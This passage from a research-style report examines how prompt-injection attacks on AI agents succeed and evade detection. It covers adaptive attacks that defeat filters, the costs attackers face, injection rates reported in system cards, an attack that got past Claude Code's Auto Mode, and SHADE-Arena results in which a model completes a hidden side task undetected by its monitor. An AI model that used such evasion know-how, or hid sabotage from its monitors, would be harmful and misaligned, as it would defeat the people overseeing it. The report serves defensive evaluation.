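The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. In the cover letter task, the share who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task, where the agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. These figures come from small groups. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly over the tasks, 15% is three people out of 20.

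Some of the warnings may have backfired. Participants who missed the attack often reported more trust in the agent after seeing reminders or alerts, and several said the warnings made the system feel safer.

The paper also concludes that technical experts are more easily fooled than other users, but the evidence is thin. Under the general warning, 6.8% of 69 experts (about five people) noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of 114 other users (about eleven), a difference that chance could easily produce.

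Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It reports that 14.1% of participants overall, about 43 people, noticed an attack, but elsewhere compares 85 people who noticed with 218 who didn't. One count may be of people and the other of tasks.

More fundamentally, every task contained an attack, so we don't know how many people would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about an honest agent. Li and colleagues measured users' detection rate but not their false-positive rate. If 5% of people find something odd in any agent's work, the 8.6% reflects little real detection. The alerts, too, appeared only alongside real attacks. In the office manager's mail program, alerts would often be false, and she might soon learn to dismiss them.

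The study still supports the main assumption behind CSR, that users rarely discover an attack on their own. It doesn't show how much it helps when the reply reveals the attack. Many of its attacks worked by corrupting the answer, with a biased ranking or an inflated price, so the harm was visible in the reply if people knew where to look. Measuring that benefit would take an experiment in which some people see covert replies, others see overt replies to the same attack, and others see replies from an agent that wasn't attacked.

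### What users know and what operators know

Users and operators may each have information that the other lacks. The firm's IT staff might have a record of the payroll file being sent to an outside address, but they can't tell from it whether the office manager asked for that. She knows she didn't, but she can't tell from the reply that the file was sent.

One remedy is for the assistant to ask the user before it sends anything. Lan and colleagues object that having to approve every network request would remove much of the benefit of an agent, and that people usually can't tell whether a technical-sounding request is legitimate. The poor response to alerts in Li and colleagues' study somewhat supports the second point. A question in plain terms, such as whether to send the payroll file to a named stranger, might get better answers, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

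Attacks that get past both the detector and the user are the most dangerous, and a test can count them directly. Lee and colleagues provide such a figure, although they don't present it that way. One of their defences was ProtectAI-v2, the detector described in the previous section, set to block any tool output it flagged. With this defence, ICoA had an ASR of 12.4% and a CSR of 7.6% on Qwen3-235B. So 7.6% of attempts got past the detector, succeeded and did not show in the reply, compared with 36.0% that succeeded covertly without the detector.

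This apparently large improvement doesn't account for false alarms. Liu found that the same detector, at its default threshold, would stop 69% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Lee and colleagues report utility only for undefended agents, so their results can't show how much ordinary work the firm would lose by using the detector.

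## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the filter and detector tests described so far used attacks written without the defence in mind. A real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one. Researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they tune against the defence being tested, usually over many attempts.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences found an ASR near zero, but the adaptive attacks reached an ASR above 90% against most of the twelve. The attackers included automated search programs, models trained by trial and error, and more than 500 people in a prize competition.

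Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had an ASR as low as 1% against these defences, while an adaptive search exceeded 95% against both.

The 1% is due more to the model than to the defence. The model was trained to resist injections, and the fixed attack worked on it in only 5% of scenarios even without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked in 30% of scenarios without a defence and 28% with spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini it never worked, so any defence would have looked perfect against it. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini without a defence and 47% with spotlighting, so the paper's summary that prompting defences add no robustness is too strong for that model.

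The table shows the results for four filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | User tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The filters block what they flag, so these ASRs are undetected success rates, but Nasr and colleagues give no matching false-positive rates. They say only that the filters raise more false alarms than the other defences, citing the number of tasks completed. Protect AI and PIGuard nearly halved that number, which fits Liu's finding that both would stop most harmless AgentDojo tasks at their default thresholds. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their slight robustness at a tolerable false-positive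 rate.

They also warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they kept each defence's original benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. For one defence, Data Sentinel, they report the accuracy with which the hijacked model did the attacker's task, which was over 80%, rather than an ASR.

The fixed and adaptive columns also measure different things, because the fixed attack is a single template, while the search had up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only one success. Some of the rise from 30% to 100% on the undefended model may therefore come from extra attempts. Comparing each filter with no filter under the same search is safer, and in that comparison only PIGuard made much difference.

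### Why fixed attacks overstate detection

An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attacks, so the strongest adaptive attacker does at least as well as someone using only those. The detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore an upper bound on the rate for the attacks that the strongest attacker would choose.

Reporting success and detection together doesn't remove this weakness. In a four-cell table for PIGuard, the share of scenarios with unflagged successes would have been zero under the fixed attack and 71% under the adaptive search. The detection rates that Liu and Xin and colleagues measured also come from fixed attacks, so they are upper bounds.

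In a small test reported in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) found that an open-source detector caught 19 of 20 fixed attacks and none of 20 adaptive ones. In a related test, another detector also caught none of 20 adaptive attacks, but a combination of several detectors caught all 20. The attacker had tuned those inputs against one detector and not against the combination, so the test doesn't show how well the combination would detect attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues report getting past combined filters too.

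The upper bound applies to the attack that finally works. An attacker may set off many alarms while looking for it.

### Tramèr's result on detecting altered images

Research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, gives reason to doubt that detecting an attack is easier than making a model behave correctly despite it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, then proved a formal link between detecting such examples and classifying them correctly.

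Take a classifier that can also reject an image as suspicious. Suppose it labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε of it. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and is right about every version within ε/2:

1. Run the system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label, which must be correct.
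2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for something it doesn't reject. The original lies within that distance, so the search will find at least one such image.
3. Use the label of whatever the search finds. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct as well.

The search would take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector's results implied a classifier that was right about at least 75% of images at a distance where the best known classifier was right about 30%. The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any known. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

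The word "Nearly" in the title refers to the halved distance and the impractical search. The scepticism also depends on a judgement that extra computation at the time of use wouldn't produce much better classifiers, which Tramèr supports with evidence but doesn't prove.

Little of the theorem applies to language models. It requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of size for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch doesn't satisfy this condition. An instruction planted in an email is much like such a patch.

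Counting edited words would give a valid distance, but small edits to text can change the right answer. If two honest emails differ only in whether a meeting is at three or four o'clock, their correct summaries differ, so no system could satisfy the theorem's starting assumption for both. The theorem also covers only detectors that examine one input at a time, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that uses an account's history.

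A detector that caught every injection with few false alarms could reliably tell instructions from data, which language models themselves cannot do. A claim to have built one needs more support than a good score on fixed attacks.

### The strongest attacker or the attacker's costs

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence by whether it stops the strongest attacker, who knows its design and has ample computing power. They say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. By their standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of chips can beat it in a day.

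Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count the attacker's costs instead. (Carlini and Tramèr are also authors of *The Attacker Moves Second*, so these are hardly rival camps.) They argue that a flagged query costs far more than an ordinary one because it can lead to a suspended account:

cost = (all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

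"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" reports that a security filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries that existing attacks made to an image classifier. It recommends that papers report both total and flagged queries, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. Attackers can also adapt to avoid being flagged. The paper's own attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed hundreds of times as many unflagged ones.

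The two approaches can give different results for the same defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions. An attacker who knew this design had an ASR of 95% on Llama 3.3 70B, so MELON fails if judged by the strongest attacker. But in the competition's one task using MELON, it cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on from 11.1% to 0.4%, which means an attacker would need about 28 times as many submissions per success. On one version of GPT-5, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%, so the benefit may depend on the model.

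Testing against the strongest attacker shows whether a firm can rely on the defence to stop somebody determined. Measuring the effort and risk of detection that attackers face shows how many will give up or get caught before they succeed. The second measurement helps only if attackers have to practise on the firm's own system. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are available to anyone, so an attacker could rehearse against a private copy and send an office manager only the email that works, without the firm's IT staff seeing any of the failed attempts.

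Several papers from 2026 propose ways to measure how much effort or money a jailbreak takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for measuring effort because two models can both have an ASR of 100% even when one takes ten times as much work to break. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives successes a lower score when they took more steps, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares attacks at an equal number of queries, partly because repeated queries can lead to suspension. Counting queries, or the dollars spent on them, still doesn't distinguish flagged queries from the rest.

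### Alerts raised during the search

To calculate the chance of success before the first alert with the earlier formula, researchers need a record of the alerts that failed attempts raise. Nasr and colleagues' experiment produced this data, since their search program received the filter's verdict on each attempt as feedback. However, their results table gives the median number of queries but not the number of flags. The median also leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so it understates the effort needed against the stronger defences.

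*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much flagging queries can matter. An automated search found jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries costing $330, and past a GPT-5 input filter after 800,000 queries costing $210. The searches raised many flags, but the test accounts were exempt from bans. If 1% of the 660,000 queries had been flagged and each flag had cost the attacker a $5 account, the flags would have added $33,000 to the $330 cost. Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to look for patterns across many queries as well as judge each one separately.

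*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran 6,000 attack conversations past a monitor that adds up signs of harm from one message to the next. The attack succeeded in 42% of them, and nearly nine in ten of those successes raised no alarm, so roughly 37% of all the attack conversations were undetected successes. The monitor did no better than flagging conversations at random, since it raised an alarm in about 14% of the attack conversations and more than 14% of harmless ones. The study comes close to the joint record of success and detection that a defender needs, although it counts alarms within single conversations and not over an attacker's whole search.

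### Defences that have held up so far

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL that plan the agent's actions before it reads outside text, because most of their test attacks could not have worked against that design. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, with an automated attacker that learns only whether each injection worked. They call Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study a valuable stress test but object that it is hard to reproduce because people often helped create its attacks.

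The attacker had only six rounds per target. On GPT-4o-mini, that was enough to raise the ASR against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, held the ASR to 7.7%, compared with 52.4% without a defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced utility by at most seven percentage points.

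The user's request also made a large difference. With PIGuard on, 17% of attacks succeeded when the user had specified the whole task, and 54% succeeded when the user had told the agent to take its instructions from a document, for instance by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. An office manager who tells her agent to "deal with" her email is taking a bigger risk than one who asks for a summary.

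Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent. Progent cut the ASR on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a single handwritten attack template and describe the result as one small data point.

Some detectors and monitors have done well too, mostly in tests run by their own developers. *AttriGuard* (2026) adapted Nasr and colleagues' search to attack its own defence, and reports an ASR of 6.6% on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the ASR against a jailbreak detector from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4%. Their replacement limited an attacker with full knowledge of it to an ASR of 7%, but used 13 times as much computation. Anthropic's latest classifiers also largely withstood 1,700 hours of attacks by people.

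An attack may fail only because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) tried an adaptive attack on its own defence, but in most set-ups the attack program had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, show how much the attacker's ability matters. They tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to trigger a harmless but unrelated action, with the defences outside the model switched off. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models attacking Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in none of the scenarios within 150 queries. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking a copy of itself, succeeded in 13% within 150 queries and 34% within 320. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported an adaptive ASR of zero.

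Experience also helped the attacker. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker failed in 35% of scenarios when it started each one from scratch, but in only 5% when it could reuse what had worked before.

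## What developers and government testers disclose

Few firms run attacks like these themselves before they buy an agent. Most rely on the developer's system card, a report published with a new model that describes how the developer tested it. Some cards became much more detailed about prompt injection during 2026, but each developer still chooses its own test.

### Anthropic's cards from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

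In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported separate attack success rates for the settings an agent works in, such as a code editor or a web browser. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

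If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of failing on each attempt, almost all of them would have failed within 200 attempts. About a fifth did not fail, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The figures 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the safeguards protected three of them, which is weak evidence for a gap of 21 percentage points.

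The card for Opus 4.8 followed in May. Professional attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of the attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In coding, an automated attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the coding results were worse than those for the earlier Opus 4.7.

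These pairs of rates suggest that the safeguards stop roughly 98% of otherwise successful attacks in the browser and 70% in coding. The estimates are only rough because attackers who run into a safeguard change what they try. The safeguards behind the 0.5% rate come only with Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. A firm that builds its own browser agent on the model doesn't get them, so 31.5% is a better starting point for estimating its attack success rate.

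The 0.5% is a share of attempts and amounts to six or seven successes out of 1,290. These could all have happened in one environment or each in a different one, so the share of environments with at least one success could be anywhere from 0.8% to about 5%. Anthropic reports that share in a separate column, and it is the better figure for a firm whose attackers can try again.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, released in the summer, had an attack success rate in the browser of 3.7% without safeguards and 0% across 129 scenarios with Auto Mode. Auto Mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The smaller Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93% without safeguards.

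The 3.7% is probably a share of attempts, like Opus 4.8's 31.5%, because Sonnet 5's 0.93% matches 12 successes in 1,290 attempts but no whole number of successes out of 129. If the attackers were equally able and persistent in both tests, the new model cut the share of attempts that succeeded by nearly 90% without safeguards.

The unit is easier to misread in a figure for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports a success rate of 0.41% for coding injections against them, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is presumably a rate for single attempts, because VentureBeat describes the 2.09% that way. A reader could mistake it for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 attempts, which would be 56% at that rate if the attempts were independent.

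### Several developers' models on one benchmark

The best comparison between developers comes from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, which hosted the public competition described earlier. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of the results, and The Decoder adds the one for Fable 5. A dash means neither source gives a rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
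|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, so the tenfold gap between them probably reflects a real difference. Small gaps are much weaker evidence. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet their rates differ by 0.2 percentage points, and Opus 5 leads them by less than one point.

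Anthropic presumably had to test its rivals' models through their commercial services, with any filters those companies had added. Some rows may therefore describe a whole product and others a model alone. This would tend to improve the rivals' results, though, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

The ranking may not hold on other surfaces. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 2.0% against 5.9%, but worse in the browser test, at 3.7% against 0.93%. A firm that used the Gray Swan result to choose between them for a browser agent would pick the wrong one, at least if it planned to run the model without Auto Mode.

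### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI publishes a robustness score, where higher is better. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services, while the older GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, this drop of 0.035 means the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, a roughly eighteenfold increase.

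GPT-5.5's 3.7% and Opus 5's identical browser rate without safeguards are hardly comparable, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew about and Anthropic tested a different surface. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where both models faced the same test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts ten times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 5.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, and 97.13% against indirect injection. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80% on the indirect test. Cross took both indirect scores from another blog's reading of OpenAI's October card, so they need checking against the card before anyone relies on them. If they are right, indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's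 *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. The indirect score is the relevant one for the office manager, because the hostile instruction is in a stranger's email.

Readers can't tell from a single score how often persistent attackers would succeed. If attempts were independent, a 2.87% success rate per attempt would give a 35% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. But the same calculation gives 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the measured rate was 20.0%.

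Google said Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but had published no attack success rate for it as of May 2026, according to VentureBeat. The tests by Kurakin and colleagues described in the previous section found success rates of up to 34% within 320 queries for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, with outside defences off. Meta's figures are for its detectors rather than a model. PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

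The table puts these results side by side, with robustness scores converted to success rates.

| Result | Surface | Attacks | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Repeated attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive program | Single attempts | 7.03% without, 2.09% with |
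| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional attackers | Share of 1,290 attempts | 31.5% without, 0.5% with |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | Probably share of 1,290 attempts | 3.7% without, 0% with |
| GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | One overall score | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI's own test | One overall score | 2.87% |
| Meta's detectors | AgentDojo | Public benchmark | Benchmark cases | 17.6% without, 1.75% with |

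Only the two browser rows for Opus can reasonably be compared. Converting a robustness score into a success rate makes the scales run in the same direction, but it doesn't remove any other differences.

Comparisons of cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 card after publication, as TechRepublic reported in August. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 within a week, though the correction was not about injection. Newer cards now cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the Anthropic card, lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. Buyers of these newer models should start with each model's own card, because Anthropic's browser rate fell from 31.5% to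 3.7% in about two months.

### False alarms from the safeguards

Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder gives a false-positive rate (FPR) alongside the attack success rates of 0.5% and 0% for Anthropic's injection safeguards. A safeguard that blocked every web page would also have an attack success rate of 0%. VentureBeat's grid compares the developers on safety documents, benchmarks, surfaces, repeated attempts, headline rates, bounties and whether they disclosed a decline, but it has no row for false alarms.

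Anthropic does publish some figures of this kind for its safeguards against misuse, such as the refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers discussed earlier. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the model's misuse safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. This trigger rate includes real misuse, but if nearly all sessions are harmless, the FPR per session can't be much above 5%.

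The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic says the classifiers still block some benign uses. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, meaning it seldom declines a harmless request. These results all concern users' requests. An injection filter can wrongly block other content, such as an ordinary email from a supplier, and a low over-refusal rate is no evidence about how often that happens.

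AlignmentCheck, one of Meta's two detectors, flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues described earlier. Meta's own test, in which attack success fell to 1.75%, may have used a different set-up, so its false-alarm rate wasn't necessarily 17.3%. But that figure is high enough that a buyer should ask what the rate was in Meta's test.

Anthropic has published a joint measure of success and evasion, but for a different threat. In its SHADE-Arena benchmark, the model itself tries to complete a suspicious side task while an automated monitor watches. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, with extended thinking on, completed the side task undetected in 18% of cases when the monitor was set to Anthropic's internal detection threshold. This is an undetected success rate at a chosen operating point, much like the one Bryniarski and colleagues used for images.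 Developers could report prompt injections the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, covers prompt injection and monitor evasion in separate chapters about 40 pages apart.

### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection, designed an attack specifically for Claude Code in Auto Mode. It worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

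The test wasn't precise enough to justify the two decimal places in 0.00%. Repeating a scenario ten times shows whether the agent behaves consistently, but it doesn't add a new kind of attack. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, and even that limit applies only to attacks similar to the 72, which didn't include Rehberger's.

His figure measures how reliably one attack works after somebody has found it, and leaves out any effort spent on ideas that failed. It doesn't show that Auto Mode stops only about a quarter of injections, but it does disprove any claim that Auto Mode makes injection impossible. Heaton, a technology adviser, seems right that both numbers could have been reported honestly, since the commissioned test measured something narrower than most readers would assume.

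Auto Mode is supposed to block what it recognises as dangerous, so the 60% to 80% is effectively an undetected success rate with Auto Mode as the observer. It doesn't measure whether a developer watching the screen or a firm's network monitoring would have noticed the attacks.

The case also casts doubt on a common argument for layered defences, that an attacker has to beat each layer independently. The Decoder says this of Auto Mode's two layers in the browser. In Heaton's account of the attack on Claude Code, nothing told the agent to do anything harmful, and each of its decisions was defensible on its own. An input scan and an action check would both find little to flag in an attack like that, so they are likely to miss it together. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks.

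According to Heaton, Rehberger concluded that an automatic check doesn't replace running the agent where it can't do damage and watching what it does. Watching the agent also requires a detector, which has false alarms of its own.

### When the AI is the attacker

In the tests described so far, the AI system is the target. Government testers also measure how well AI agents carry out attacks, usually on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in December 2026 for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in.

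GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change a rapid advance.

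AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate on this network, under these conditions, above roughly 74%. They don't measure how often a defender would have noticed. Earlier in 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges, unlike well-defended real networks, lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts, so an agent on such a range can set off any number of alerts without consequence.

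A count of alerts would be unusually informative here because every run succeeded, so the detection rate alone would determine the undetected success rate. If ordinary monitoring software had raised an alert in nine of the 12 runs, the other three would have been undetected successes.

The time of the alert would also matter, because an alert in the first hour of a five-hour attack gives staff a chance to cut the intruder off, while one in the last minute mostly helps with the clean-up. Live defenders could also lower the success rate, and an agent that knew about them might move more slowly and act less conspicuously. Recording alerts on a range without defenders would therefore give a first estimate that could be too high or too low. On a network where only the attacker is active, every alert is correct, so the testers would also need to simulate ordinary staff at work.

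Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of short challenges covering network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. That is a generous standard for an attacker who has to avoid detection, because failed attempts may set off alarms.

### How common injections are in real traffic

A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are, and public incident counts are a poor guide to that. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the greatest security risk for applications built on language models. The ranking reflects the judgement of practitioners. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to OWASP, prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten on raw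 incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' hard work against injection, which leaves fewer successful attacks to reach a public database. That may be right, but an incident enters a database only if an attack takes place, succeeds, and is noticed and reported. The count would also be low if attackers rarely attempted injection, or if most successes were covert like those Lee and colleagues measured. The count is consistent with all three explanations, and a defender would respond to each differently. OWASP's definition of prompt injection also includes hostile input from the user, so its category is wider than indirect injection.

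Known vulnerabilities don't measure how common attacks are either. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a crafted email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. It shows that the office manager's problem can occur in a widely used product, but not how many of the next 10,000 emails to her firm will contain an attack.

A firm could try to estimate prevalence from its own filter. The share of traffic that the filter flags is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is prevalence, and rearranging gives:

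π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The earlier filter has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. If it flags 1.089% of the firm's mail, the estimated prevalence of attacks is 0.1%, or one email in a thousand. But if the true FPR on this firm's mail is 0.9%, the same flagged share implies about two attacks per thousand, and if it is 1.1%, the estimate is below zero. FPRs in the earlier experiments varied far more than this between kinds of text, so the calculation is useless when attacks are rare.

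Checking the alerts by hand works better. In 100,000 emails, the staff would check 1,089 alerts and find 90 real attacks, and dividing by the TPR gives an estimated total of 100 attacks. This estimate could still be wrong because the TPR normally comes from a benchmark. If the filter catches only 45% of the attacks that this firm actually receives, the true total is 200. To find out, the staff would have to look for attacks among the unflagged emails. With the better filter, only about one unflagged email in 10,000 is an attack, so they would need to read around 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one.

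Prevalence may change too quickly to measure. Cross reports that OpenAI's red team, its in-house attackers, found injections that spread in simulated environments when a hijacked agent copied the malicious text into its email replies, files and Slack posts. If that happened inside a firm, one successful attack could produce hundreds more within hours, most of them from colleagues' accounts. The filter's precision would rise sharply with prevalence, but staff would have the least time to read its alerts.

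## What a joint report should contain

Reports of this kind have already improved in two neighbouring fields. Researchers studying the privacy of training data replaced average accuracy with the detection rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR). MITRE, a US non-profit that tests commercial security products, added false alarms to its published results, though companies still quoted those results misleadingly.

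### From average accuracy to low false-positive rates

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Here the attacker runs the detector, and a false positive is a record wrongly flagged as being in that data.

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, pointed out that earlier studies had reported accuracy, precision and recall for members but not how often the attacks wrongly flagged non-members as members. That rate was high, which matters because most records are not in any given training set.

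In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. One of their examples is a simple attack on an image classifier, which guesses that an image was in the training set (a "member") whenever the model's error on it is small. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. Of the 1% of images it was most confident were members, only 48% were, slightly below chance.

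Judging attacks at low false-positive rates (FPRs) changed which ones looked strong. One published attack with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at low FPRs, while another with 53.5% accuracy did better there. Carlini and colleagues built an attack, LiRA, that was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low FPRs. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus in favour of this measure but cites only four papers for it, including the one that introduced LiRA.

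Carlini and colleagues preferred TPR and FPR to precision because the share of members is often unknown. Neither rate accounts for that share, so a reader who forgets it can still overestimate how many of an attack's flags are right. Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to publish the full TPR-FPR curve, since a single FPR is only one point on it.

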